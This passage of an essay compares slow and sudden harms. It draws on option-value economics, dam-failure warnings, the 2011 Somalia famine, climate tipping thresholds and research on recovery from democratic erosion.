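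The average matches the theory well, but the differences between people do not. The size of someone's social circle barely predicted how many deaths they would find most frightening (a correlation of 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero). The size of their town made no reliable difference either, even though 100 deaths would be far more likely to include one's friends in a village than in a city. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero acknowledge that 100 may simply be the group size that comes to mind most easily. They also didn't compare fast deaths with slow ones, since none of their scenarios spread the deaths over years.

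If fear does level off at around 100 deaths, it is a poor measure of whether a modern society could recover from a loss. A city can lose 100 people and carry on, and a loss large enough to prevent a whole country from recovering would be far larger.

Fear of one large blow can also draw attention away from small risks that persist. Kimmel, Clark and Tilman (2022), in *Impact of multiple small and persistent threats on extinction risk*, calculate the chance that a species dies out when it faces the same risk E in each of τ periods:

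P = 1 − (1 − E)^τ

The species has a chance of 1 − E of surviving each period, and it has to survive all of them. A 1% risk per decade becomes 9.6% over a century and 18.2% over two centuries. A 1% risk per *year* becomes 63% over a century. Few people would accept a single gamble with a 63% chance of ruin, but a 1% annual risk looks just as small each year it continues.

That 63% is the chance that the event happens at least once. The event may be sudden, but that doesn't determine whether it is permanent. A town with a 1% chance of a severe flood each year will probably have one within a century, and will probably rebuild. A species can't recover from extinction.

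The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same and that surviving one period is no evidence about the risk in the next. Kimmel and colleagues consider risks that rise or fall over time, too. If conservationists could halve a 1% risk every decade, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the threat lasted.

Slow losses can also make a later sudden loss more harmful. Kimmel and colleagues note that persistent threats can make a species slower to recover from natural disturbances. In the imaginary group above, suppose that slow losses have already reduced the population from 100 to 70. A storm that kills 25 people then leaves 45, which is too few to recover. The same storm would have left the original group with 75, enough to survive. An onlooker would probably blame the storm, even though the slow losses removed more people.

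### Losing the chance to learn

Speed can also matter when people don't yet know whether something is harmful. In the 1970s, economists began to study how the chance of learning more later should affect irreversible decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the best-known work. The legal scholar Sunstein describes its example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008): the authorities could either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If they preserve the forest, they can still cut it down should they later find that it has little value, but they can't restore it if they cut it down and then find that it was precious.

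Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice, whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Averaging leaves out the fact that they will know more later and could act on it.

*Option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open while information arrives. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, because they also use "option value" for something else. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best choice one could commit to now.

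Suppose that adopting a new technology brings a benefit of 10 now. The technology has a 70% chance of being benign, in which case it brings another 20 later. It has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 100 later. If people withdraw the harmful technology in time, they avoid the whole loss and keep the first 10.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with withdrawal always possible | 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24 |
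| Adopt now, with withdrawal never possible | 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −6 |
| Wait for the answer, then adopt only if benign | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |

People should adopt the technology immediately if they can always withdraw it, because waiting only loses them the first 10, but they should wait if they can never withdraw it.

Waiting can be best even when irreversible adoption looks worthwhile. If the possible loss were 50 instead of 100, irreversible adoption would be worth 10 + 14 − 15 = 9. An analyst who compared adopting now only with never adopting, which is worth 0, would wrongly recommend adopting now. Waiting would still be worth 14, so the option value would be 14 − 9 = 5.

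Usually people can't be certain that withdrawal will succeed or that it will fail. Let c be the chance that it succeeds when the technology turns out to be harmful. With the original loss of 100, adopting now is worth

24 − 30(1 − c)

The 30 is the expected loss (0.3 × 100), and 1 − c is the chance that nobody prevents the loss. Adoption is better than waiting only if c is greater than two thirds.

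This assumes that people will learn the answer whether or not anyone adopts the technology, perhaps from a research programme. If they can learn it only by adopting the technology, waiting is worth zero, so adoption is better whenever c is greater than 0.2. People should then accept a much lower chance of correction.

They might do better still with a small trial. Suppose a trial at one tenth of full scale shows whether the technology is harmful, with one tenth of the benefits and harms. It brings a benefit of 1 now and allows full adoption later if the technology is benign, which is worth 14 on average. If the technology is harmful, the trial causes a loss of 10, which lowers its expected value by 3. The trial is worth 12 in total, even if nobody can undo its harm. But this only works if the harm is proportional to the size of the trial, and the harm from an escaped virus, for example, may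 not be.

If the benefits and losses are fixed, and we ignore the added harm of losing things earlier, suddenness affects the decision only through c, the chance of successful withdrawal. A sudden harm might leave a 10% chance, making adoption worth −3. A slow harm that people noticed and acted on might leave an 80% chance, making adoption worth 18. But if people recognised a slow harm too late, c could also be 10%, and adoption would again be worth −3. In practice, c depends on how soon people recognise the harm and how long they take to act.

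### When waiting is irreversible too

Irreversible actions can still be worth taking. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if no new information will arrive. In the example, waiting without learning anything gives up the first 10 and leaves the same gamble for later.

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein argues that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska for five years, nobody can use that oil during those years. If the technology in the example is a medicine, the 10 that people give up by waiting may include the lives of patients who die before it reaches them.

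People may also lose the opportunity entirely if they wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can no longer adopt the technology after waiting, perhaps because the only people who know how to make it have moved on. Waiting is then worth 7 instead of 14, and adopting now is better if c is greater than about 0.43.

The choice is harder when both options risk serious irreversible losses. Sunstein accepts the judge Richard Posner's argument that cutting greenhouse gas emissions early buys an option to slow or stop global warming later at a lower cost. But he adds that a company that replaces its power plants can't get the money back, and that using less fossil fuel may mean more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Because both choices carry irreversible losses, irreversibility alone can't decide between them, so Sunstein compares the sizes and probabilities of the losses.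 He still thinks that the losses from climate change justify cutting emissions.

Sometimes carrying on as before is the irreversible choice. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) studied pollution that gradually damages a lake. If the authorities control the pollution now and then learn that the lake was never close to irreversible damage, they can allow the pollution to resume. If they do nothing and the trout disappear, controlling the pollution later won't bring them back. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for acting early on pollution, whereas it strengthened the case for holding back on logging a forest.

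A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), describes the policy as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while people acquire new information. That works for a forest, which stays intact if left alone, but the status quo at the lake is a steady flow of pollution. Continuing it would use up the option that people want to preserve. People who respond to a slow harm by waiting for better evidence can lose the option this way without taking any dramatic step.

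Economists also disagree about how generally option value favours caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that Arrow and Fisher, and also Henry, proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise in a straight line with the amount invested. Many real choices are about how much to do, such as how many acres to clear, and each extra acre may be worth less than the one before. Later economists found that in some such cases, the prospect of learning more could lead people to keep *less* flexibility.

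Narain and colleagues reply that some of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the original result. They think the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which arises when people are very reluctant to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another (a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution). So option value is a good reason for caution in many decisions, but not necessarily in all of them.

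The effect can also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a large effect. The cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvements. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and it measured how much people value learning, which may differ from how much learning would help them.

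Keeping options open isn't always desirable either. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People who expect to be tempted later, or who expect interest groups to pressure future governments, may want to make some choices hard to undo. A high c would then have a drawback, because whoever could withdraw a harmful technology might also be able to withdraw a useful safeguard.

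Finally, even without a sudden event, people can lose the chance to use what they learn. Sunstein discusses a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about a US law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Breyer argued that an agency creates a risk of irreparable harm when it starts a project before studying it, partly because officials are less willing to abandon a project they have nearly finished. A bad environmental report might stop work on a forest road on the first day of construction but change nothing a year later, even though most of the trees could still be standing.

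## Does a slow onset leave more time to respond?

Years may pass between the first sign of a slow harm and its full extent, which seems to improve the chance of correcting it in time. But people can use up those years before a remedy takes effect.

### How to work out the spare time

The time that people have to spare is

spare time = correction window − response time

A slow threat can leave too little time to respond if people recognise it late. Suppose people recognise a fast threat on day 1, and it becomes irreversible on day 10. The correction window is nine days, so if the response takes three days, they have six to spare. Now suppose they recognise a slow threat only in year 9, and it becomes irreversible in year 12. The window is three years but the response takes five, so they are two years short, even though the slow threat took more than 400 times as long to become irreversible.

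Counting from the first sign of each threat shows where the years went:

spare time = time to the point of no return − time to recognise the threat − response time

The time to spare is the total time available, minus the time it takes to recognize the threat and the time it takes to respond. This is 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 days for the fast threat and 12 − 9 − 5 = −2 years for the slow one, so the response to the slow threat comes two years too late. A slow onset increases the total time, but recognition and response may also take longer. Small changes are hard to tell from ordinary variation, which delays recognition. The response may take longer if people have had years to build their lives around the cause of the harm, as they have with fossil fuels.

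In the slow example, people would finish responding just in time if they recognised the threat in year 7 instead of year 9. Preparation could also help. A government that had already passed the necessary law and trained the staff might cut the response from five years to two, which would leave a year to spare even if the threat were recognised in year 9.

A plan with an estimated spare time of zero isn't very safe, because all these times are estimates. If the true spare time is as likely to be below the estimate as above it, the plan will fail about half the time.

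### An hour's warning below a dam

Dam failures are a good test of how much a warning helps. The flood may arrive within minutes, but people can often save themselves by going to higher ground, which is also quick. Graham (1999) wrote *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure* for the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that manages dams. He based the procedure on about 40 floods, many from dam failures, which he sorted by severity, warning time and how well people understood the danger.

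A low-severity flood leaves buildings on their foundations. A medium-severity flood destroys homes but leaves trees or wreckage for people to take refuge in, and a high-severity flood sweeps the area clean. Warning time is the time between the first official or media warning in an area and the water's arrival there. Understanding is "precise" if the people giving the warning know how bad the flood is, usually because someone has seen it upstream, and "vague" if they don't.

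The table gives the average share of people at risk who died in the floods he studied, with the range in brackets, and the share he recommends for estimating future deaths.

| Severity | Warning | Understanding | Observed deaths | Recommended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | – | 76% (30–100%) | 75% |
| Medium | None | – | 14% (2–43%) | 15% |
| Medium | 15–60 minutes | Vague | 1.4% (one case) | 4% |
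| Medium | 15–60 minutes | Precise | 1% (one case) | 2% |
| Medium | Over 60 minutes | Vague | 5% (one case) | 3% |
| Medium | Over 60 minutes | Precise | 3.5% (0–8%) | 1% |
| Low | None | – | 0.7% (0–2.5%) | 1% |
| Low | 15–60 minutes | Vague | 0.95% (0.7–1.2%) | 0.7% |
| Low | 15–60 minutes | Precise | 0% (one case) | 0.2% |
| Low | Over 60 minutes | Vague | No cases | 0.03% |
| Low | Over 60 minutes | Precise | 0.03% (0–0.2%) | 0.02% |

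If a medium flood threatened 1,000 people, the recommended figures would predict 150 deaths without a warning and 10 with a precise warning of more than an hour.

The observed figures are better evidence that some warning saves lives than that a longer warning saves more. In medium floods, a larger share of people died after more than an hour's warning than after 15 to 60 minutes. This is probably due to chance, since three of the four averages each come from a single case. Graham adjusted the figures to give a consistent pattern, and says he did so by judgement rather than statistical analysis. The recommended figures therefore partly reflect an assumption that more warning is better.

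Warned floods may also be milder. Places far from a dam get more warning, and the water has lost much of its force by the time it reaches them. Graham raises this problem with two earlier methods, and sorting the floods by severity partly solves it. But he found no high-severity flood in which people had been warned. For such a flood, he suggests applying the 75% rate to whoever stays behind, but gives no guidance on how many people that would be.

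Two of Graham's cases show the contrast. When Teton Dam in Idaho failed around noon on 5 June 1976, warnings had started 75 minutes earlier. The flood destroyed more than 700 homes, but only 11 of the 25,000 people at risk died. Laurel Run Dam in Pennsylvania failed at 2:35 one morning in July 1977, and nobody warned the people asleep in the narrow valley below. Of the 150 people at risk, 40 died. Graham thinks that a failure at Teton at 3 a.m. would have killed hundreds, and that a warning at Laurel Run would have prevented nearly all the deaths.

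The warning at Teton saved lives because an hour is enough time to leave a town, but it couldn't save the houses because repairing a dam takes far longer. The same event can therefore leave plenty of spare time to prevent one loss and none to prevent another.

A longer warning had much less effect at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889. About three hours before the South Fork Dam failed, its keeper rode to a nearby community, and someone there telegraphed a warning to Johnstown. People largely ignored the message, and flooding in the streets already made it harder to leave. About 2,209 people died. At Buffalo Creek in West Virginia in 1972, warnings began only after a dam of coal waste had failed. People had already heard at least four false alarms, so few reacted, and 125 died.

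How early a warning comes also depends on who is watching, so dams that fail equally fast may get different amounts of warning. For an earth dam that water erodes from within in normal weather, Graham typically expects the first warning an hour before failure if the dam fails by day in view of many people, but an hour after the flood reaches a populated area if it fails at night with nobody nearby.

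None of these numbers is precise. For a town of 10,000 people facing a medium flood with an hour and a half of warning, the two earlier methods predict 2 and about 7 deaths, and Graham's predicts 100. The Bureau of Reclamation has since replaced his procedure. According to *Reclamation's revised empirical method*, the new one uses 50% more case histories but requires more judgement in choosing a fatality rate. Warning time and the intensity of the flood are still its most important factors, according to the Bureau's *Reclamation's Life Loss Estimating Methodology (RCEM)* (2019).

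### Eleven months' warning in Somalia

The disaster in southern Somalia was much slower, and people had a much longer warning. The United Nations declared a famine there in July 2011. *When early warning is not enough* (2012), a Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) paper by Hillbruner and Moloney, reports that early warnings had been coming for 11 months. FEWS NET, which the US government funds, issued many of the warnings with a unit run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

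ENN, a network that publishes research on nutrition in emergencies, describes how the warnings became more specific. A warning in December 2010 called for "preemptive action" to protect livelihoods and avoid a more expensive effort to save lives later. In February 2011 several agencies met to plan for different scenarios. On 15 March FEWS NET warned that the situation was already alarming and even average rains from March to May would leave food critically short until May or June. Its worst-case forecast was localised famine and a significant rise in child deaths.

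A large international response came only after the famine declaration. Bailey (2012) writes in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* that warnings built up over a year while the humanitarian system "remained dormant". About 258,000 people probably died between October 2010 and April 2012, half of them under five, according to an estimate reported in IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). That period begins nine months before the declaration.

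The delay had causes beyond a failure to read the forecasts. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, conclude that the war in the south and the tactics of those fighting it were the main factor that turned a food crisis into a famine. ENN's summary of the research, *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, lists five missing conditions for a timely response: a presence on the ground, access to the people in need, enough money, the capacity to operate, and legal protection for aid work. Anti-terrorism laws had restricted aid because an armed group, al-Shabaab, controlled much of the area.

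More warning would not have removed most of these obstacles. A donor can approve money within weeks, but negotiating access to a war zone or changing a law may take years. If the response includes those steps, the response time was probably longer than 11 months, so the spare time was negative even though the forecasts were early and good.

The forecast's uncertainty also caused delay. The famine warning of 15 March depended on worst-case assumptions, so a cautious donor might have waited to see whether the rains came. But waiting until the end of May would have used up more than half the time between that warning and the declaration. As with the polluted lake, the harm continued while people waited for better information.

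In February 2017, after another drought, the UN again warned of famine in Somalia. This time donors and agencies expanded aid early in the year, and no famine followed, although many people still died of hunger and disease. The comparison suggests that the earlier response helped, but it can't show how much, because the droughts differed and other conditions had changed. Al-Shabaab had lost several major towns since 2011, so agencies could reach more people, and donors remembered the earlier famine. The warnings had already been good in 2011, so the improvement by 2017 was mostly in the ability to respond.

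### Noticing a change that comes in small steps

Experts recognised the danger in Somalia, but people may fail to recognise other slow harms until very late. A healthy frog tries to get out of slowly heating water as it becomes uncomfortably warm, so the usual illustration of this failure, a frog that stays in the water until it boils to death, is false. The evidence that people miss slow harms is also weaker than the story's popularity suggests.

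The best-known experiments on misconduct are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In the first of four studies, 76 participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and decided whether to approve estimates of how much money it contained. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount, which was always about $10. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The others saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for the last six rounds.

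Gino and Bazerman reported that participants approved 52% of the inflated estimates after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved, with a small risk of a $5 penalty, so some may have noticed the inflation and taken the money. In the fourth study, which paid its 65 participants only for correct judgements, approvals fell to 19% after the gradual rise and 3% after the jump.

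In 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. The paper is no longer good evidence that people notice gradual misconduct less easily than sudden misconduct, though one failed replication doesn't prove that they notice both equally easily.

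Research on people's own misconduct also doesn't consistently find that gradual change makes it more likely. PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) describes four studies in which people were more likely to pay a bribe when the opportunity came suddenly than when they approached it in steps. Those studies don't settle the question, though, because being tempted differs from noticing what somebody else is doing.

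Better evidence comes from Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, which a journal published in revised form in 2025. They told 799 people in the United States about an imaginary town where residents skate on a lake in winter. Each participant saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019, which showed either the average winter temperature or only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched each temperature graph with a freezing graph that had the same correlation with time.

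People who saw the yes-or-no lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, while those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought that the temperature had changed more, although they had seen only the lake record. *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025), a summary of the published version, reports a modest main difference of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

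A further experiment suggests a reason. Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether the data they saw contained a point where the pattern changed markedly. All the graphs showed steady change, but 73% of those who saw the lake record reported such a point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who reported one rated the effect of climate change higher.

A statistical model helps explain why. For each year, it calculates how likely the whole record would be if the odds of freezing, or the average temperature, had changed abruptly in that year. A slightly warmer winter could easily be part of the normal spread of temperatures, so the model can't clearly identify one year. A lake record has no such spread because it lists each winter only as frozen or unfrozen. When mostly frozen winters give way to mostly unfrozen ones, the model narrows the change to a few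 likely years. But it assumes that one abrupt change took place, so it explains why people might agree on a date better than why they believe in a sudden change at all.

The effect also appeared among 247 people shown real records from five lakes (7.8 against 6.7). The researchers had picked the lakes with the strongest trends, so the difference could be smaller for a typical lake. Losing a place to skate may also upset people more than seeing temperatures rise on a graph. When the researchers gave the same yes-or-no data less emotional labels, the change made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

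The experiments' main limitation for judging time to respond is that every participant saw 80 years of data at once. People who live through a slow change see one winter at a time and may forget earlier ones. The experiments also measured how serious a change seemed rather than how soon people noticed it. A rating of 6.6 out of 10 suggests that most people who saw the temperature graph did notice a change.

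Liu and colleagues cite a survey in Florida in which many residents couldn't detect five-year increases in temperature, and their beliefs and political loyalties influenced their sense of the risk more than the temperatures did. Failing to notice the warming isn't clearly a mistake, because five years of warming can be small compared with the ordinary difference between one year and the next. Someone who waits for a slow trend to stand out from that variation may be reasoning well about the data and still run out of time to respond.

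### Where to set the alarm

A warning reduces harm when someone recognises it and a response is ready, and a slow onset guarantees neither. Deciding in advance what will count as an alarm can speed up recognition. Liu and colleagues recommend clear thresholds for unacceptable conditions, which turn a gradual trend into a yes-or-no question. Some slow changes, such as a growing dependence on AI, may not have a threshold as obvious as a lake that no longer freezes.

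A threshold can also be reached too late to prevent the harm. A famine declaration is a yes-or-no signal, and the one in 2011 got the world's attention. But the technical standard for famine requires at least two deaths per 10,000 people per day, along with extreme hunger and widespread malnutrition. By the time an area meets that standard, many people have already died, so a declaration can only confirm that a famine is under way.

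To be useful, an alarm has to go off at least one response time before the point of no return. In the slow example, that means year 7 at the latest, when the evidence will be weaker than in year 9. Earlier alarms will more often be false.

People may have good reason to accept many false alarms. Suppose early aid costs $10 million and reliably prevents a famine that would otherwise require $50 million of emergency aid. Sending early aid saves money on average whenever the chance of famine is above 20%, even before counting the lives saved. At a 25% chance, three out of four early responses would go to places where no famine was coming.

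A donor who saw only those three might conclude that the forecasters always exaggerate, and then ignore the next warning, as the residents of Buffalo Creek did. Donors and aid agencies can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which forecast will release the money. They would still pay for false alarms, but they wouldn't lose weeks arguing over each warning.

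## Can slow changes be harder to undo than sudden ones?

Even if people become alarmed in time, they still have to reverse the change, which may get harder the longer it has been going on. Slow changes go on for longer, so they have more time to become irreversible.

### How a change becomes hard to undo

Some changes speed themselves up through *self-reinforcing feedback*. Trees in a tropical forest cool the ground around them, so losing trees makes the region hotter, and the heat kills more trees. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to cause similar feedback among the economy, culture and the state.

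Feedback can cause *hysteresis*, which means that restoring the original conditions doesn't restore the original state. *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of the Amazon in which bare ground is 5°C hotter than full forest. Let T be the temperature the region would have if it were fully forested. Solving the paper's equations with its values shows that an established forest survives until T reaches about 34.7°C, then dies back. But trees can spread again over bare ground only when T falls below about 32.5°C, because the ground is hotter without trees to cool it.

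If T rose from 34.6°C to 34.8°C and killed the forest, returning to 34.6°C would therefore not bring it back. The region would have to cool by more than two degrees. Between the temperature at which the forest dies and the lower one at which it regrows, either forest or bare ground can persist, depending on what happened earlier. The forest in this model dies quickly, so hysteresis isn't limited to slow changes.

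People also make investments that only pay off if a change stays in place. After a town replaces its trams with roads, families buy cars and shops move to the outskirts. Bringing back the trams would then mean laying new track and abandoning shops that nobody can reach without a car. These costs are a reason to keep the roads, unlike the money already spent, which is gone either way. Economists call it *lock-in* when the cost of switching keeps people with a choice they would no longer make if starting again.

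Other changes remove the people who could reverse them. A hospital that stops performing an operation can start again a month later, while its surgeons still remember how. After 20 years, those surgeons have retired without training replacements. A feedback can take effect within minutes, but investments and retirements usually take years, so they are more of an obstacle to undoing slow changes than sudden ones.

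### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British academic, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose replacing a harmful technology would cost 10 in the year it appears, plus 5 for every year that people have built their lives around it, and that replacing it is worth 50. If researchers establish the harm in year 6, replacement costs 40 and is worth doing. If they establish it in year 10, replacement costs 60, more than it is worth, so the harm has become irreversible.

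Better forecasts would help, but Collingridge doubted that anyone could make them reliably enough. He recommended keeping technologies easy to change. If the cost of replacement rose by only 2 a year, it would be 30 in year 10, and people could still afford to correct their mistake.

Slow adoption doesn't cause the dilemma. If everyone had adopted the technology in its first year, replacement might have cost 60 before anyone had studied its effects. Slow adoption gives researchers more time to find a harm while few people depend on the technology, but the extra time doesn't help if the harm appears only when nearly everyone uses it, as with traffic jams.

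The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and public health experts warned about lead poisoning within a couple of years, before most drivers depended on the fuel. Sales continued, but the last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021, so late correction was also possible, though it came after nearly a century of exposure.

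### When a slow system gives people time

Slowness can be an advantage if the system is slow to respond. A *tipping threshold* is a level of pressure, such as an amount of global warming, above which a system's present state cannot last. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, showed mathematically that a system can cross its threshold and still return if the pressure falls soon enough.

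In the 2021 paper, the condition for a safe return is

χ < 16τ² / t²

The overshoot time, t, is how long the pressure stays above the threshold. The system's timescale, τ, is how long it takes to recover from a small disturbance when the pressure is at its final level. The relative size of the overshoot, χ, is the distance from the threshold up to the peak divided by the distance from the final level up to the threshold. If the threshold is 2°C of warming, and temperatures peak at 2.5°C before settling at 1.5°C, χ is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

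This is an inverse-square relation, so doubling the time above the threshold cuts the permissible overshoot to a quarter. When χ is 1, the system returns if t is less than four times τ. A system with a timescale of 100 years could therefore spend almost 400 years above its threshold and still return, but one with a timescale of two years would have less than eight years.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues applied this to simple models of four parts of the climate. They gave a slow-melting ice cap a threshold of 2°C, and the fast-responding Amazon forest a higher one. Two scenarios had opposite results:

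| Warming | Ice cap | Amazon forest |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks at 3.5°C and settles at 1.5°C after 350 years | Melts | Survives, because warming never reaches its threshold |
| Peaks at 5°C and settles at 1.5°C after 120 years | Survives | Dies back |

The ice cap survives the hotter scenario because the heat doesn't last long enough to melt it. The Atlantic currents that carry warm water north behave similarly in another of the models, where their threshold is 4°C. They recovered from a 2°C overshoot when temperatures settled within 1,150 years, but collapsed after a 1°C overshoot when temperatures took about 3,500 years to settle. After that collapse, no amount of further cooling restored them.

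In a slow system, the point of no return comes some time after the threshold. So even if part of the West Antarctic ice sheet has already passed its threshold, as Lenton and colleagues feared, that alone wouldn't prove the ice can't be saved.

The condition is an approximation that assumes the pressure rises and falls symmetrically, and slowly compared with the system's own movements. Random disturbances can tip a system even if the pressure never reaches the threshold. The real thresholds are very uncertain. The models also treat each system separately, although the collapse of one might bring another closer to collapse.

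The main practical difficulty is cooling the planet fast enough. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have the technology to do this at the rate the safe scenarios require. If they don't, the ice cap's slow response only delays its loss.

The delay can also hide the danger. In one illustration, warming rises steadily and crosses the threshold for both a fast system and a slow one in year 50. The fast system tips almost immediately, but the slow one doesn't fully tip until about year 100. Someone watching the slow system might see little change for decades and conclude that scientists had set the threshold too low. Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) quotes a scientist named Lade, who worried that people could misread the results as permission to do nothing for a century or more.

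In all these models, the people who could reduce the warming are outside the system, so melting ice doesn't stop a government from cutting emissions. But people who are losing political control may also be losing the courts, elections and newspapers they would use to regain it.

### How often democracies recover

In a *coup*, soldiers or other insiders seize the government illegally, usually within hours or days. *Democratic erosion* is a slower process in which an elected government weakens the institutions that could restrain or replace it, often through laws that look legitimate individually. According to *U-turns*, a 2025 policy brief from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, such governments typically attack the media and civil society first.

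V-Dem's index of electoral democracy scores countries from 0 to 1 each year. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) used it to measure how often democracies survive once they start to decline. They counted a decline if a country's score fell by at least 0.01 in one year and by at least 0.10 in total. They counted a breakdown if a democracy became a closed autocracy, which has no meaningful elections for its leaders, or spent at least one election or five years as an autocracy with unfair elections.

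In a typical year, only about 2% of the democracies that weren't already declining began to decline. But between 1900 and 2019 there were 96 declines, in 64 countries. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 (23%) ended with democracy intact. The true rate of successful resistance is probably higher, because a decline that people stop before it reaches 0.10 isn't counted.

But breakdown was often temporary. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted how often a substantial recovery followed a decline within five years. They found 98 of these "turnarounds" among 204 declines that ended between 1900 and 2022, a rate of 48%. In 91 of the 98, the country roughly regained or exceeded its earlier score. Another 40 declines were still under way, and if none led to a turnaround, the rate would be 40%. Nord (2025) later counted 102 turnarounds in 198 declines,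 or 52%.

Unlike Boese and colleagues' sample, Nord and colleagues' includes countries that were already autocracies and became harsher. More than half of the 98 turnarounds began in such countries. Among declines between 1900 and 2023 that began in democracies, V-Dem reports that 46% ended in a recovery after democracy had broken down. Since 1994, democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 declines with a known outcome, and returned in just over half of those 41.

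Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, doubt that these recoveries mean much. They looked only at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and asked whether each one kept its recovered level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, about 82% of the countries that returned to their old level kept it that long. Since then only two have, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. These figures come from small samples, with about 20 recoveries in each period. But Kaufman (2025) briefly surveyed countries where would-be authoritarians had lost office, and also found those countries' experiences troubling.

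### Do countries recover more easily from coups?

These rates don't show whether coups are easier to reverse than erosion, because the samples mix the two. Bianchi and colleagues point out that the samples also include foreign occupations, such as the German occupation of the Netherlands in the Second World War. A fair comparison would sort the declines by how they happened and follow each group for the same number of years. Cassani and Tomini have done some of this sorting, for 46 moves towards autocracy between 1990 and 2015. But a recovery rate for coups would still have to be compared with a rate for erosion that uses the same definition of recovery.

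Seven of Nord and colleagues' 98 turnarounds left the country substantially less democratic than before. The declines in those seven lasted 5.6 years on average, compared with 2.9 years for all 98. This is only weak evidence that slow declines do more lasting damage, because the seven countries also fell much further, by 0.42 on the index compared with 0.24, and one of them, the Gambia, had suffered a coup.

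V-Dem reports in its policy brief that, as of January 2025, no democracy had broken down and then regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. It concludes that opponents need to act within about one electoral cycle. That is probably good advice, but the pattern partly follows from how researchers measure length, since a decline reversed in year five can't last ten years. Some governments may also have lasted longer because they were harder to remove from the beginning.

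Some countries also recover from a loss of democracy too late to be included in a study of fast recoveries. Argentina's armed forces took power in 1976 and gave it up in 1983. Nord and colleagues don't count this as a turnaround because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery, and their rule allows at most five. Ghana had a coup at the end of 1981 and began to democratise again in 1992.

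### Losing control and losing the means of repair

Nord and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which they do not test, for why a short coup might be easier to undo. If soldiers suspend parliament and the courts but soon leave, the same members and judges can return to work with their knowledge and procedures intact. A government that gradually dismantles these institutions, or turns them to its own purposes, leaves its successors much more to rebuild.

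Suppose a country has 100 independent judges, and ten retire every year. An elected government replaces each with a loyalist. After five years the independent judges no longer have a majority, although the courts never closed and no single year seemed decisive. In a similar country, soldiers close the courts overnight. If the soldiers fall from power two years later, about 80 of the original judges are still young enough to return.

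The second country lost its courts faster but kept the means to restore them for longer. But if the soldiers stayed for ten years, all 100 would have reached retirement, and the country might be no better off than the first.

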